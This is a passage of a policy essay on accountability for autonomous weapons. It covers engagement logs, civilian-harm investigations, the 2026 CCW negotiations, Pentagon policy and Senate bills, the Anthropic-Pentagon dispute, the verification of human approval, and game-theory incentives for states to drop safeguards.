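Airlines have used a similar system for decades. A modern flight data recorder keeps 25 hours of data in a case built to survive an impact of 3,400 g and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers took nearly two years to recover its recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres. The data still showed that the speed readings had become unreliable and that the pilots had then held the aircraft in a stall.

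A recorder of that kind weighs several kilograms, as much as many small drones can lift. A lighter one would be less likely to survive, especially on an attack drone that carries its own warhead and is meant to explode.

The larger difference between air crash investigations and military reviews is who conducts them. International civil aviation rules give a role to the country where the crash happened and to the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built and where its operator is based. The rules also say that investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not assign blame, so that people have less reason to hide their mistakes. An army at war usually investigates its own attacks, and its enemy would use the findings against it.

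In January 2020, Iranian missiles shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days, and French experts didn't read the aircraft's recorders until July. The recorders could show what had happened on the aircraft, but not why a crew on the ground had fired. In its report, Iran blamed a missile unit for moving without realigning its equipment, which put its bearings off by more than 100 degrees. A Canadian government team concluded in 2021 that Iran had not supported its account with enough evidence. Without the unit's data, outsiders could neither confirm nor rule out Iran's explanation.

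Good recordings don't guarantee a quick correction. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, recorder data pointed to the flight-control software within weeks. The US regulator estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first, bringing the total killed in the two crashes to 346.

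### Lost records

A drone that fires on a radar can fly home with its log, but a Harpy destroys itself and its log along with the radar. Jamming also stops a weapon from transmitting its log at the time when the weapon is most likely to be acting alone.

If 30% of logs survive, each independently of the others, and an army makes four wrong attacks, the chance that all four logs are lost is 0.7⁴, or 24%. To reduce that chance to 5%, 53% of logs would have to survive. If one jammer blocked all four transmissions, the logs would tend to survive or disappear together, and with 30% survival the chance of losing all four could be as high as 70%.

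When some of a weapon's logs are lost, the remaining ones can make it look safer than it is. For example, if a drone makes more mistakes and loses more of its logs when it is jammed, the remaining logs will understate how often it makes mistakes.

| Conditions | Attacks | Wrong attacks | Surviving logs | Wrong attacks expected in those logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 600 | 12 | 270 | 5.4 |
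| Jamming | 400 | 40 | 30 | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 52 | 300 | 8.4 |

The true error rate is 5.2%, but an analyst who counted errors in the surviving logs would find 2.8% on average. If the ground station recorded which flights the enemy jammed, the analyst could calculate separate error rates for jammed and unjammed flights and weight each by its number of attacks. The corrected estimate would be right on average, but it would depend heavily on about three wrong attacks in 30 logs.

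A second drone could film the strike and bring back the images, which would also show what the missile hit. A weapon could instead eject a memory chip before impact, though somebody would have to find it, possibly behind enemy lines. The cheapest improvement is to send the short text record before the attack. Designers could program the weapon not to fire until the ground station confirms receipt, but the enemy could then stop every attack with a jammer.

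### Records that do not explain

A complete log of the attack on the tanker records that the software gave the image a score of 0.97, but not why. A neural network computes its score through millions or billions of small calculations, and none of them corresponds to a reason such as "raised pipe".

Engineers can rerun the network on altered versions of the image only if the log contains the original image and the exact software version, not just the label and the score. If they paint out the pipe and the score drops to 0.10, the pipe was probably decisive in that image. If the score drops only when they also remove the mud on the cab, the cause was the combination of pipe and mud, which nobody would have thought to test.

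Tools that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision are less reliable than they look. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's learned values with random ones, erasing what it had learned. Some popular tools still highlighted almost the same parts of the image, so their highlights could not have explained the network's learned behaviour. An investigator who relied on such a tool might convince a court of the wrong cause of an attack.

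An army can often prevent a repeat of a mistaken attack without fully explaining the mistake, for instance by keeping drones away from roads that tankers use. But if engineers don't know what misled the software, they can't be sure that a correction for milk tankers also works for concrete mixers.

### How well armies find their own mistakes

Most of the evidence comes from attacks in which people chose the targets. It suggests that armies fail to count many of the civilians they kill, often because nobody goes to the site to check.

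Video alone can miss civilian casualties. In *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* (2014), Larry Lewis, the former US adviser on civilian harm, described a set of 21 air attacks in Afghanistan that had harmed civilians. The first assessments, based on aerial video, missed the casualties in 19 of the attacks. Investigators on the ground found those casualties later. A weapon's camera is no better able to see people inside a building or under rubble.

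For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They interviewed survivors and officials, examined bomb fragments and satellite images, and sent coordinates to the American-led coalition to check which strikes it had carried out. About one in five of the 103 coalition strikes in three areas had killed civilians, 31 times the rate of one in 157 implied by the coalition's own figures. The gap across Iraq may have been smaller, because the three areas were populated and the wider campaign included strikes on empty desert, but it would have to be far smaller for the official count to be right.

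Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars concluded in 2019 that the coalition had killed more than 1,600 civilians during the four-month battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa. Amnesty's researchers had visited over 200 strike sites. The coalition had acknowledged 159 deaths. A 2022 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave a range of 744 to 1,600 civilian deaths, the lowest of which is more than four times the coalition's figure.

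Official investigators often work without the evidence that outsiders collect. *In Search of Answers* (2020), by Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, examined 228 American military investigations from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria and found that only 16% included a site visit. Khan later obtained 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian harm from the air war against Islamic State, and found one site visit among them. Visits can be too dangerous when the enemy controls the area, but investigators can telephone survivors or ask local organisations for photographs.

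An army may also misread its own recording. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Although the military had video of the strike, its most senior officer called the attack "righteous". The military admitted the mistake 19 days later, a week after The New York Times published an investigation based on interviews and security-camera footage.

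Recordings can also go missing within a military. In 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The defence ministry later told a government-appointed committee examining the attack that the aircraft's video no longer existed. In 2025 the ministry found the video at an air base.

Few investigations lead to a finding of fault. In 2025 the research group Action on Armed Violence counted English-language media reports of 52 Israeli military investigations into alleged abuses in Gaza and the West Bank since October 2023. The military had closed seven without finding fault, and 39 were unresolved or had no published outcome. Unresolved cases may still end in a finding of fault, and media reports give an incomplete sample. But a review still open after a year and a half is too late to correct a weapon in daily use.

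Engagement logs would help with some of these failures. If the log survived, an army could no longer dismiss a complaint on the grounds that it had no record of a strike in the area. Logs would not make investigators visit a village or take a survivor's account seriously.

### The American civilian harm programme

The United States had begun to address these problems. In August 2022 the Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved a plan to improve how the military prevents, investigates and responds to civilian harm. The Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past incidents and spread the lessons. In December 2023 it instructed commands to consider information from outside the military when assessing reports of harm.

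In March 2025, news organisations reported that Hegseth's Pentagon was moving to close both the centre and the policy office that ran the plan. Congress had written the centre into law, so the Pentagon could reduce its work but needed legislation to abolish it. Supporters of the closures wanted commanders to concentrate on fighting. But the programme's staff were the obvious people to compare autonomous weapons' logs from different commands and notice if the same software had failed twice.

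The United States did not attend the September 2026 NATO meeting on protecting civilians, which suggests that the policy has not reversed. The cuts may also have slowed the Pentagon's still unpublished investigation of the Minab school strike, but there is no public evidence of this.

### The legal duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of civilians, and to bring them before a court. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches by their forces. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, every state must also investigate war crimes allegedly committed by its own armed forces.

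These duties mainly concern suspected crimes, and there may be no crime if careful people send out a well-tested drone and it hits a tanker. A government could then argue that it has nothing to investigate, but it can't know that everyone was careful until someone has checked. *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2019), by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, recommends establishing the basic facts first and then deciding whether the case needs a criminal or an administrative investigation. This approach suits software errors much better, because an administrative inquiry can get a weapon fixed without accusing anyone.

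Under Box V of the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law, and to take appropriate action. The draft didn't specify what records states must keep. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) describes the same weakness in American state laws on civilian AI, which require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence to preserve.

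According to the UN transcript, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed adding, at the CCW talks on 2 September 2026, that states should keep "records such as operational logs", in enough detail to reconstruct how the weapon functioned. This was the most practical proposal on the subject that week, because an engineer could design a weapon to produce such records.

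Governments disagreed about whether the text should mention investigation at all. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on it as interference in states' internal affairs. The United States complained that the paragraph turned good practice into an obligation, and asked to replace "must" with "should". According to the UN transcript, Pakistan answered that the paragraph prescribed no particular institution or procedure, and that customary law already contains a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Ukraine also regarded the duty as customary law.

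The next morning the Chair cut the paragraph to what he called its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the UN transcript. He removed the words on investigation, reporting and appropriate action. The British delegate pointed out that the sentence no longer specified what the internal mechanisms were for, and suggested "addressing incidents". Russia still wanted only to encourage states to have such mechanisms, while the United States and Britain preferred "need to" and Panama wanted to keep "must". The Chair did not mention investigation when he summarised the adopted report a week later, according to another UN transcript.

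States that already had a duty to investigate still have it. The negotiators gave up a chance to extend that duty clearly to autonomous weapons and to wrong attacks that may not be crimes.

### How traceability and explainability left the text

Investigators can use a log only if the designers built the weapon to produce one. Two terms used at the September talks, traceability and explainability, relate to this design requirement. The British delegate described traceability as the ability to reconstruct an AI system's history, data and decision logic. Explainability means people can understand why the system produced a particular output.

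Reaching Critical Will reports that some participants at a January 2026 consultation noted that earlier language on traceability was missing from the draft. It was back by July, when paragraph 39(c) of that month's draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC urged states to keep that paragraph.

Pakistan made the clearest case for the paragraph. Its delegate argued that a commander can judge an attack beforehand only if the weapon is predictable and reliable, and that investigators can establish individual responsibility afterwards only if the weapon's behaviour is traceable and explainable. Russia replied that nobody had agreed what the terms meant or how to apply them, though it offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates also noted the lack of agreed definitions.

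The Chair's draft of 3 September dropped explainability and kept the other three terms. According to the UN transcript of that afternoon, the United States said it would prefer to delete the whole subparagraph but was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion and objected in particular to "traceable", arguing that it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to humanitarian law. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru wanted to keep the subparagraph, and several offered to adjust the wording.

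The adopted text contains none of the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch, which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The final bargaining took place in informal sessions, so it is unclear whose objection was decisive. The November review conference also failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of US and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

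The objection to vague terms has some merit. "Explainable" could mean anything from a saved image to a complete account of a neural network, which engineers cannot yet provide. But the Pentagon itself made traceability one of its five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons applies those principles. The Utrecht proposal also answered the objection directly, since it is much easier to agree on whether a weapon keeps a log than on whether it is "traceable".

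The adopted text also left out earlier references to design and development. This matters for logs because an army cannot recover data after an attack if the weapon was not built to record it. Brazil had argued that design is the most critical phase for complying with the rest of the text.

### Who should review, and who should see the results

The unit that launched the drone should make the first check, because it can stop the next flight within minutes. It should not make the final judgment, because its officers may have chosen the search area or ignored a warning, and they know that they may also be faulted if the drone is.

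An inspector outside the chain of command has less of that conflict and can still see secret data. The US Air Force already uses two boards after serious aircraft accidents. A safety board looks for causes and can promise witnesses confidentiality, while a separate board prepares a public report. Armies could do the same for autonomous weapons, so that an operator can admit to having stopped looking at the screen without giving evidence to a prosecutor. Victims' relatives would reasonably object if the army kept all the important facts in the confidential report, so both boards should have access to the log.

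Foreign or international investigators would be even more independent, but they need permission. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières asked the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission to investigate. The commission exists to conduct such inquiries but needs the consent of the states involved, and neither the United States nor Afghanistan gave it. The American military investigated itself and disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges.

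Engineers need the full log of an attack, and prosecutors and a parliamentary committee should be able to demand it. A victim's family needs to know who attacked, what went wrong and whether the army accepts responsibility, and can learn this without seeing the target library. The public could receive yearly totals of attacks, confirmed mistakes and lost logs, because a low number of mistakes would mean very little without the number of lost logs.

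According to the UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record on 4 September that nothing in the CCW report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. An army could still publish a useful finding without sharing any of these, for example that version 4.2 misidentified a milk tanker as a radar and has been withdrawn. The manufacturer's secrets are a bigger problem during the investigation, because the army's own investigators may be unable to rerun the attack if the purchase contract doesn't give the army access to the software.

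### Do logs close the responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines whose behaviour their makers and users could not have predicted or controlled. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war. He argued that the programmer may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the commander could not foresee the particular mistake, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

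Sometimes no one seems responsible for an attack only because evidence is missing, and a log can supply it. If the log records that the commander received a photograph of tankers on the road ten minutes before launch and sent the drone anyway, the commander may be guilty of recklessness. If company records show that engineers knew version 4.2 confused tankers with radars and hid the test results, they bear much of the blame. A legal adviser at the September talks argued that people in private companies who design or test these weapons could be individually responsible too. If the log leads investigators only to the operator who pressed "approve", it may still protect that operator if it also records the misleading screen and the thirty-second deadline.

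In other cases the log will show that everyone acted carefully and the drone still killed the tanker's driver. Türkiye told the other states that individual criminal responsibility is unsettled when a weapon selects and attacks a target without human intervention. The Chair replied that this was why the text had included terms such as traceability, which were removed two days later. But traceability could only have helped establish what happened. If nobody had the guilty mind that a crime requires, the gap in criminal responsibility would remain even with a perfect recording.

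Stop Killer Robots argues that accountability depends on meaningful human control. This is persuasive for attacks on people in towns, where an army can insist that a person make the decision. For a missile defence system, it may be enough that someone is accountable for switching it on. The state can also accept responsibility without finding a guilty individual. *War Torts* (2016), by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, proposes that states pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when nobody intended it. The driver's family would then not have to prove who was at fault, but they would still need evidence of whose drone it was, which may come from the log.

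Reviews can also make it easier over time to hold commanders responsible. The first time an autonomous weapon attacks a milk tanker, the attack may have been unforeseeable. Once a review has identified the cause, a commander who sends the same version of the weapon over the same roads can no longer claim that a second such attack was unforeseeable. This gives commanders a reason to avoid reviews, since an army that never reviews its attacks can claim that it could not have foreseen any of them. Courts and inspectors should therefore ask what a commander would have known if the army had examined its logs.

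## Legal force, verification and the incentives to comply

No treaty in force in December 2026 requires a state to adopt any of the four safeguards in full. Older law and American military policy cover parts of them.

| Safeguard | Existing international law | Pentagon policy | What neither requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested environments | Weapons reviews, for states that have joined Additional Protocol I | Realistic tests, and use consistent with them | A specific error rate, or a maximum area or time |
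| Human control points | Distinction, proportionality and precautions | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | A person's approval of each attack |
| Public rules of engagement | Warnings about some mines | Nothing | Publication of the rules |
| Post-engagement review | Investigation of suspected war crimes | Data collection after fielding | A full engagement log |

Pentagon policy applies only to the American military, and the Defense Secretary can rewrite it. Additional Protocol I is a treaty with more than 170 parties, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined it. Customary law still binds these four, but states disagree about how much of the protocol has become custom.

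### The Geneva talks and their result

The text that the CCW expert group adopted in September 2026 isn't binding. The group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft. They met formally for 30 days over three years, and the Chair held many informal consultations in between.

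The text was still unfinished when the official meeting time ran out on the last day, 4 September. According to the UN transcript, the Chair proposed to "stop the clock" and called the delegates back for 7.30 that evening. They adopted the report by consensus that night. Türkiye had already explained its terms for agreeing. It reads each "must" as reflecting only a state's existing obligations, and it doesn't want the group's work to lead to a treaty.

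Because every state had a veto, the group left out much of what would have made the safeguards specific. A week later, according to another UN transcript, France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on weapons that change their own missions, technical standards for testing, and accountability in practice.

Jurist reports that the CCW's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the 128 parties gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

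The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September its delegate had asked for several more years of work, with further sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply humanitarian law to these weapons. Russia argued that existing law covers the weapons and raised procedural objections. It wants the discussion to stay in the CCW, where no decision can pass without its agreement.

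Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. Panama had suggested that the group meet for five days at most if it was going to repeat the old discussions.

The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay in prohibiting weapons that target people. The new mandate is better than another round of general discussion because the group now has to produce an instrument. But opponents of a treaty kept their veto over the instrument's legal form, and nothing in November gave them a reason not to use it in 2028.

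Even a binding protocol would take time to have any effect. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. States adopted the protocol on blinding laser weapons in October 1995, and it entered into force in July 1998.

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably have enough support, since 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024. Panama has also mentioned Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol, though that conference would probably work by consensus too. South Africa, India and South Korea all warned against splitting the discussion between forums. A treaty without the United States and Russia could contain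 much stronger rules, but it wouldn't bind two of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

### Directive 3000.09 in December 2026

The Pentagon's directive is more specific than the CCW text. Three officials review a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

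If the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives these reviews, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Secretary to send the defence committees, within 30 days, the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. The committees can't block a waiver, and the military could use the weapon for four weeks of a war before anyone in Congress learned of the waiver. The process is even harder for the public to follow. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

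President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* on 5 June 2026. It requires an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit the memorandum's general policy, which Gallego quotes as removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Pentagon could satisfy these instructions either by clarifying a few definitions or by cutting the senior reviews.

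The 90-day deadline was 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without releasing it. Members of the defence committees should know which, because a law from December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify them of changes to the directive within 30 days.

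The Pentagon is building a headquarters to speed up the adoption of drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to Trump by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating by October. The project's leaders wrote that, if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the Defense Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A single command could make it easier to compare test results and accidents across the services. But its mission is to build unmanned weapons quickly and cheaply, so it will have little reason of its own to ask for slower reviews.

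### The bills in Congress

A law would protect the safeguards better than a directive, since a Defense Secretary couldn't repeal it. The most detailed proposal is the bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the U.S. Senate received in 2026. Besides its testing rules, it would require personnel to monitor deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons consistently and to have a way to deactivate any that don't work as intended. It would also ban any use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch and prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

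The bill sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but it defines them by how dangerous a malfunction would be rather than by what a person has to do. The radar drone would clearly be in the higher level, yet that alone wouldn't determine whether an operator must approve each missile.

Jamming also leaves a drone with nobody monitoring it. The bill would exempt such a weapon if the Secretary found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, notified the defence committees and received no objection from any of them within 30 days. This test is sensible because it makes the Pentagon compare the two designs. However, a court might strike down the committees' veto, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn executive decisions without passing a law. The bill is looser than the directive on one point, because it would let an official temporarily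 waive a weapon's updated legal review during a conflict. The directive's waiver doesn't cover legal reviews.

Senator Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set requirements for human judgment, and Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a further framework that would require human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, and records of "target selection data and logic". The records requirement would legally require keeping the most important part of an engagement log.

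### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company can also try to impose a safeguard through its contracts. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, though he accepted that such weapons might become important for national defence. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military carries out.

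On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said it, too, kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

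The June memorandum strengthened the government's position. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and agencies must drop companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policy. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* adds that agencies had 120 days to update their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. Nguyen's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the United States as a customer that "cannot easily walk away" from this technology. Anthropic's bargaining power came from that dependence and shrinks with each additional supplier.

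Both sides said they didn't want fully autonomous weapons running on current models, so the dispute was mainly about who gets to decide. The Pentagon's argument has merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. But no law covered the subject, so the alternative to the company's limit was a policy that the Pentagon could change by itself.

A supplier's limit is a weak safeguard in any case. The military can buy from a competitor or use a model whose weights anyone can download, and the supplier may not be able to see what happens on a classified network. Many autonomous weapons also don't need a large language model. The radar drone, for example, could use a small image-recognition program that the army's own engineers trained.

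### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that none of the written statements from the talks included this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

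Read literally, Bessent's version would permit almost any autonomous weapon, because the commander who launches one is involved in the decision. Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a firmer understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. That agreement was also easier to accept, because neither country gains much by letting a computer start a nuclear war.

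The September 2026 agreement between the United States and China to set up a channel for AI incidents may prove more useful. If an American drone strayed and destroyed a Chinese radar, American officials could at least explain quickly that it was a fault, though China would still have to decide whether to believe them.

### Checking that a person approves each attack

If the two governments signed a promise that a person would approve every attack, neither could easily check whether the other was keeping it. A radar drone that waits for approval has the same airframe, sensors and missiles as one that doesn't. The only difference may be a single software condition that lets the second drone fire even without approval if its link to the operator is down. An army could install that version on its whole fleet in an afternoon and remove it before inspectors arrived.

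Nuclear missiles are easier to inspect than autonomous weapons because they are large and take years to build. Under New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. A missile count stays roughly right for months, but software can change so quickly that a check is out of date the same day.

#### Inspections

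Inspectors who read a drone's software would also learn its target library and its weaknesses. Few armies would allow that, and Türkiye explicitly ruled out any duty to share source code. Inspectors could instead compare the cryptographic fingerprint of the installed software with one the army registered earlier, but a rigged drone could report the registered fingerprint while running different software. A tamper-resistant chip that reports which software is running would make this harder, though the army being inspected would have had years to try to tamper with the chip.

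A deeper problem is that approval reaches the drone as a message that either a person or a computer can send. Even if inspectors proved that a drone can't fire without a coded approval, a program at the ground station could approve every target within a millisecond.

#### Sealed logs

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes that states keep records showing human control of each attack. A state would give an international body only a digital fingerprint of each record at the time and keep the record itself secret unless inspectors later asked to see it.

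Random inspection could work with few disclosures. Suppose a state makes 1,000 attacks in a year, 40 of them without human approval. Inspectors who request 50 random records have an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 40. But the state could leave those 40 attacks out of the register, or fake the approvals before it computes the fingerprints. Its enemy could expose missing records by pointing to wreckage that matches no entry, if it could prove whose weapon caused the damage. Faked approvals would be much harder to detect, unless the inspectors could also see video of the operators and interview them.

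#### Demonstrations and evidence from the battlefield

An army could invite foreign officers to watch its drone lose contact with the operator and fly home. That would prove the drone can hold fire, but not that the army will use the same mode in a war. Demonstrations are better evidence for limits that depend on hardware. A drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes can't search an area for two hours, and officers can count the missiles it carries. An army can change these limits too, but it has to build and install new parts, which takes longer and leaves more traces than a software update.

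The best evidence of autonomy so far has come from forensic work after an attack, as in Zaporizhzhia. In other cases the absence of a link to an operator is weaker evidence, because a drone may have lost contact after a person selected its target, as the drones in Operation Spiderweb could. An outside investigator may be unable to tell such a drone from one that chose its own target. States that want to verify human approval will therefore have to combine several weak checks, and they may still accuse an honest rival or miss a dishonest one.

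### The incentive to drop a safeguard

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have both programmed their drones to hold fire when they lose contact with an operator. A state that drops this safeguard can keep attacking when its drones are jammed. To use invented numbers, say it gains 4 points from this and its rival loses 4. It also loses 2 points through attacks on its own troops and trouble with its allies.

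| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: +2 |
| **A drops it** | A: +2, B: −4 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by dropping the safeguard whether B keeps it (+2 instead of 0) or drops it (−2 instead of −4). The same is true for B, so both drop it and end up with −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both kept it.

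If dropping the safeguard brings A a military gain *m* and a loss *c*, A's score changes by *m* − *c* whatever B does. The dilemma therefore arises only when *m* is greater than *c*, which depends on the safeguard. An army that skips testing gets its weapons sooner but may lose its own soldiers to them, so it has a selfish reason to do some testing. Keeping a log takes little effort and helps the army's engineers. Holding fire under jamming is the hardest safeguard to sustain, because the enemy can use jamming to stop every attack. Harm to foreign civilians adds almost nothing to *c* unless courts, allies or voters penalise the state for it.

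The history of other weapons fits this pattern. The ban on blinding lasers has held up well, and armies lose little by obeying it. By contrast, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared invasion by Russia, which had never joined the treaty.

#### What could change the payoffs

Better communications would reduce *m*. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but where it works, an army gains much less from letting the drone choose its own targets.

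Penalties would reduce the gain from dropping the safeguard. If a state that drops it has a probability *d* of being caught and then loses *s* points, the state gains only if *m* is greater than *c* + *ds*. With the numbers above and a penalty of 5 points, the chance of detection has to exceed 40% to deter the state. Allies could impose such a penalty by closing their bases, as Gallego fears they might after an accident. Having to compensate victims would also count as a penalty.

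Retaliation can sustain the safeguard without any outside penalty, but only if breaches are discovered quickly. Suppose each round is a month, and B drops the safeguard for good once it discovers that A has done so. A then gains 2 points a month until the discovery and loses 2 points a month afterwards. If δ is the chance that the contest continues from one month to the next, and discovery takes *k* months, A loses more than it gains by cheating when δ^*k* is greater than one half. This means δ has to exceed 50% if discovery takes one month, and 84% if it takes four. The threat of later retaliation is therefore little deterrent to a government that expects to lose the war within weeks.

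The model also assumes that both sides gain equally. If A's drones are much better than B's, A may prefer a war in which neither side has the safeguard, and it will then refuse any agreement. A state with few soldiers and heavily jammed drones may have the same preference.

Law can make it harder for states to copy each other's breaches. A state may not attack civilians even if its enemy does, so any safeguard that humanitarian law already requires still binds a state when its enemy violates it. A new CCW protocol would offer less protection. A state that withdrew during a war would remain bound until the war ended, but under the convention a protocol applies only between states that have accepted it. If Russia did not accept it, the protocol would not require a Ukrainian commander to hold fire against Russian forces.

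### Would safeguards legitimise weapons that states should ban?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think regulating them is a mistake, because once states have agreed on search areas, error rates and log formats, a government can present any weapon that meets the standard as responsible, and companies can advertise it as compliant. The safeguards also don't address the belief that it is wrong for a machine to choose which people die, however accurately it does so. Only a person's real decision about each attack, not better testing, could answer that objection.

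The main campaigns want regulation as well as prohibition. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the September draft's "structure of prohibitions and regulations". Under this approach, states would ban weapons that target people or that nobody can adequately control, and set limits on the rest.

The history of landmines gives some support to combining regulation with prohibition. In 1996 states strengthened the CCW's rules on mines. Many governments and campaigners found the new rules too weak, and a year later governments concluded a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so regulation evidently didn't prevent a ban. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the ban but did accept the 1996 rules, which placed them under some legal limits on mines.

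The objection is strongest for weapons that target people in towns, where none of the safeguards works well and approved procedures would mostly help governments excuse their use. It is much weaker for a ship's missile defences, which states are not going to give up. A ban would be no easier to verify than a limit, because software also determines whether a drone's target profile describes a truck or a person. But a ban would be simpler to state, and a government accused of using a banned weapon couldn't reply that it had set a reasonable search area.

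India has the opposite worry, that the talks will stigmatise useful technology. A ban is partly meant to stigmatise what it prohibits, so India's worry is a good reason to define a ban narrowly.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia and Israel argue that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, and they are right about its main rules. A commander who sends the radar drone over a busy road without checking for civilians may violate the duty of precautions even without a new treaty. New rules also carry a risk, because a commander could follow a weak list of agreed measures and claim to have done enough, even where the older law required more. Panama insisted in September that nobody may interpret the adopted text in a way that conflicts with existing obligations.

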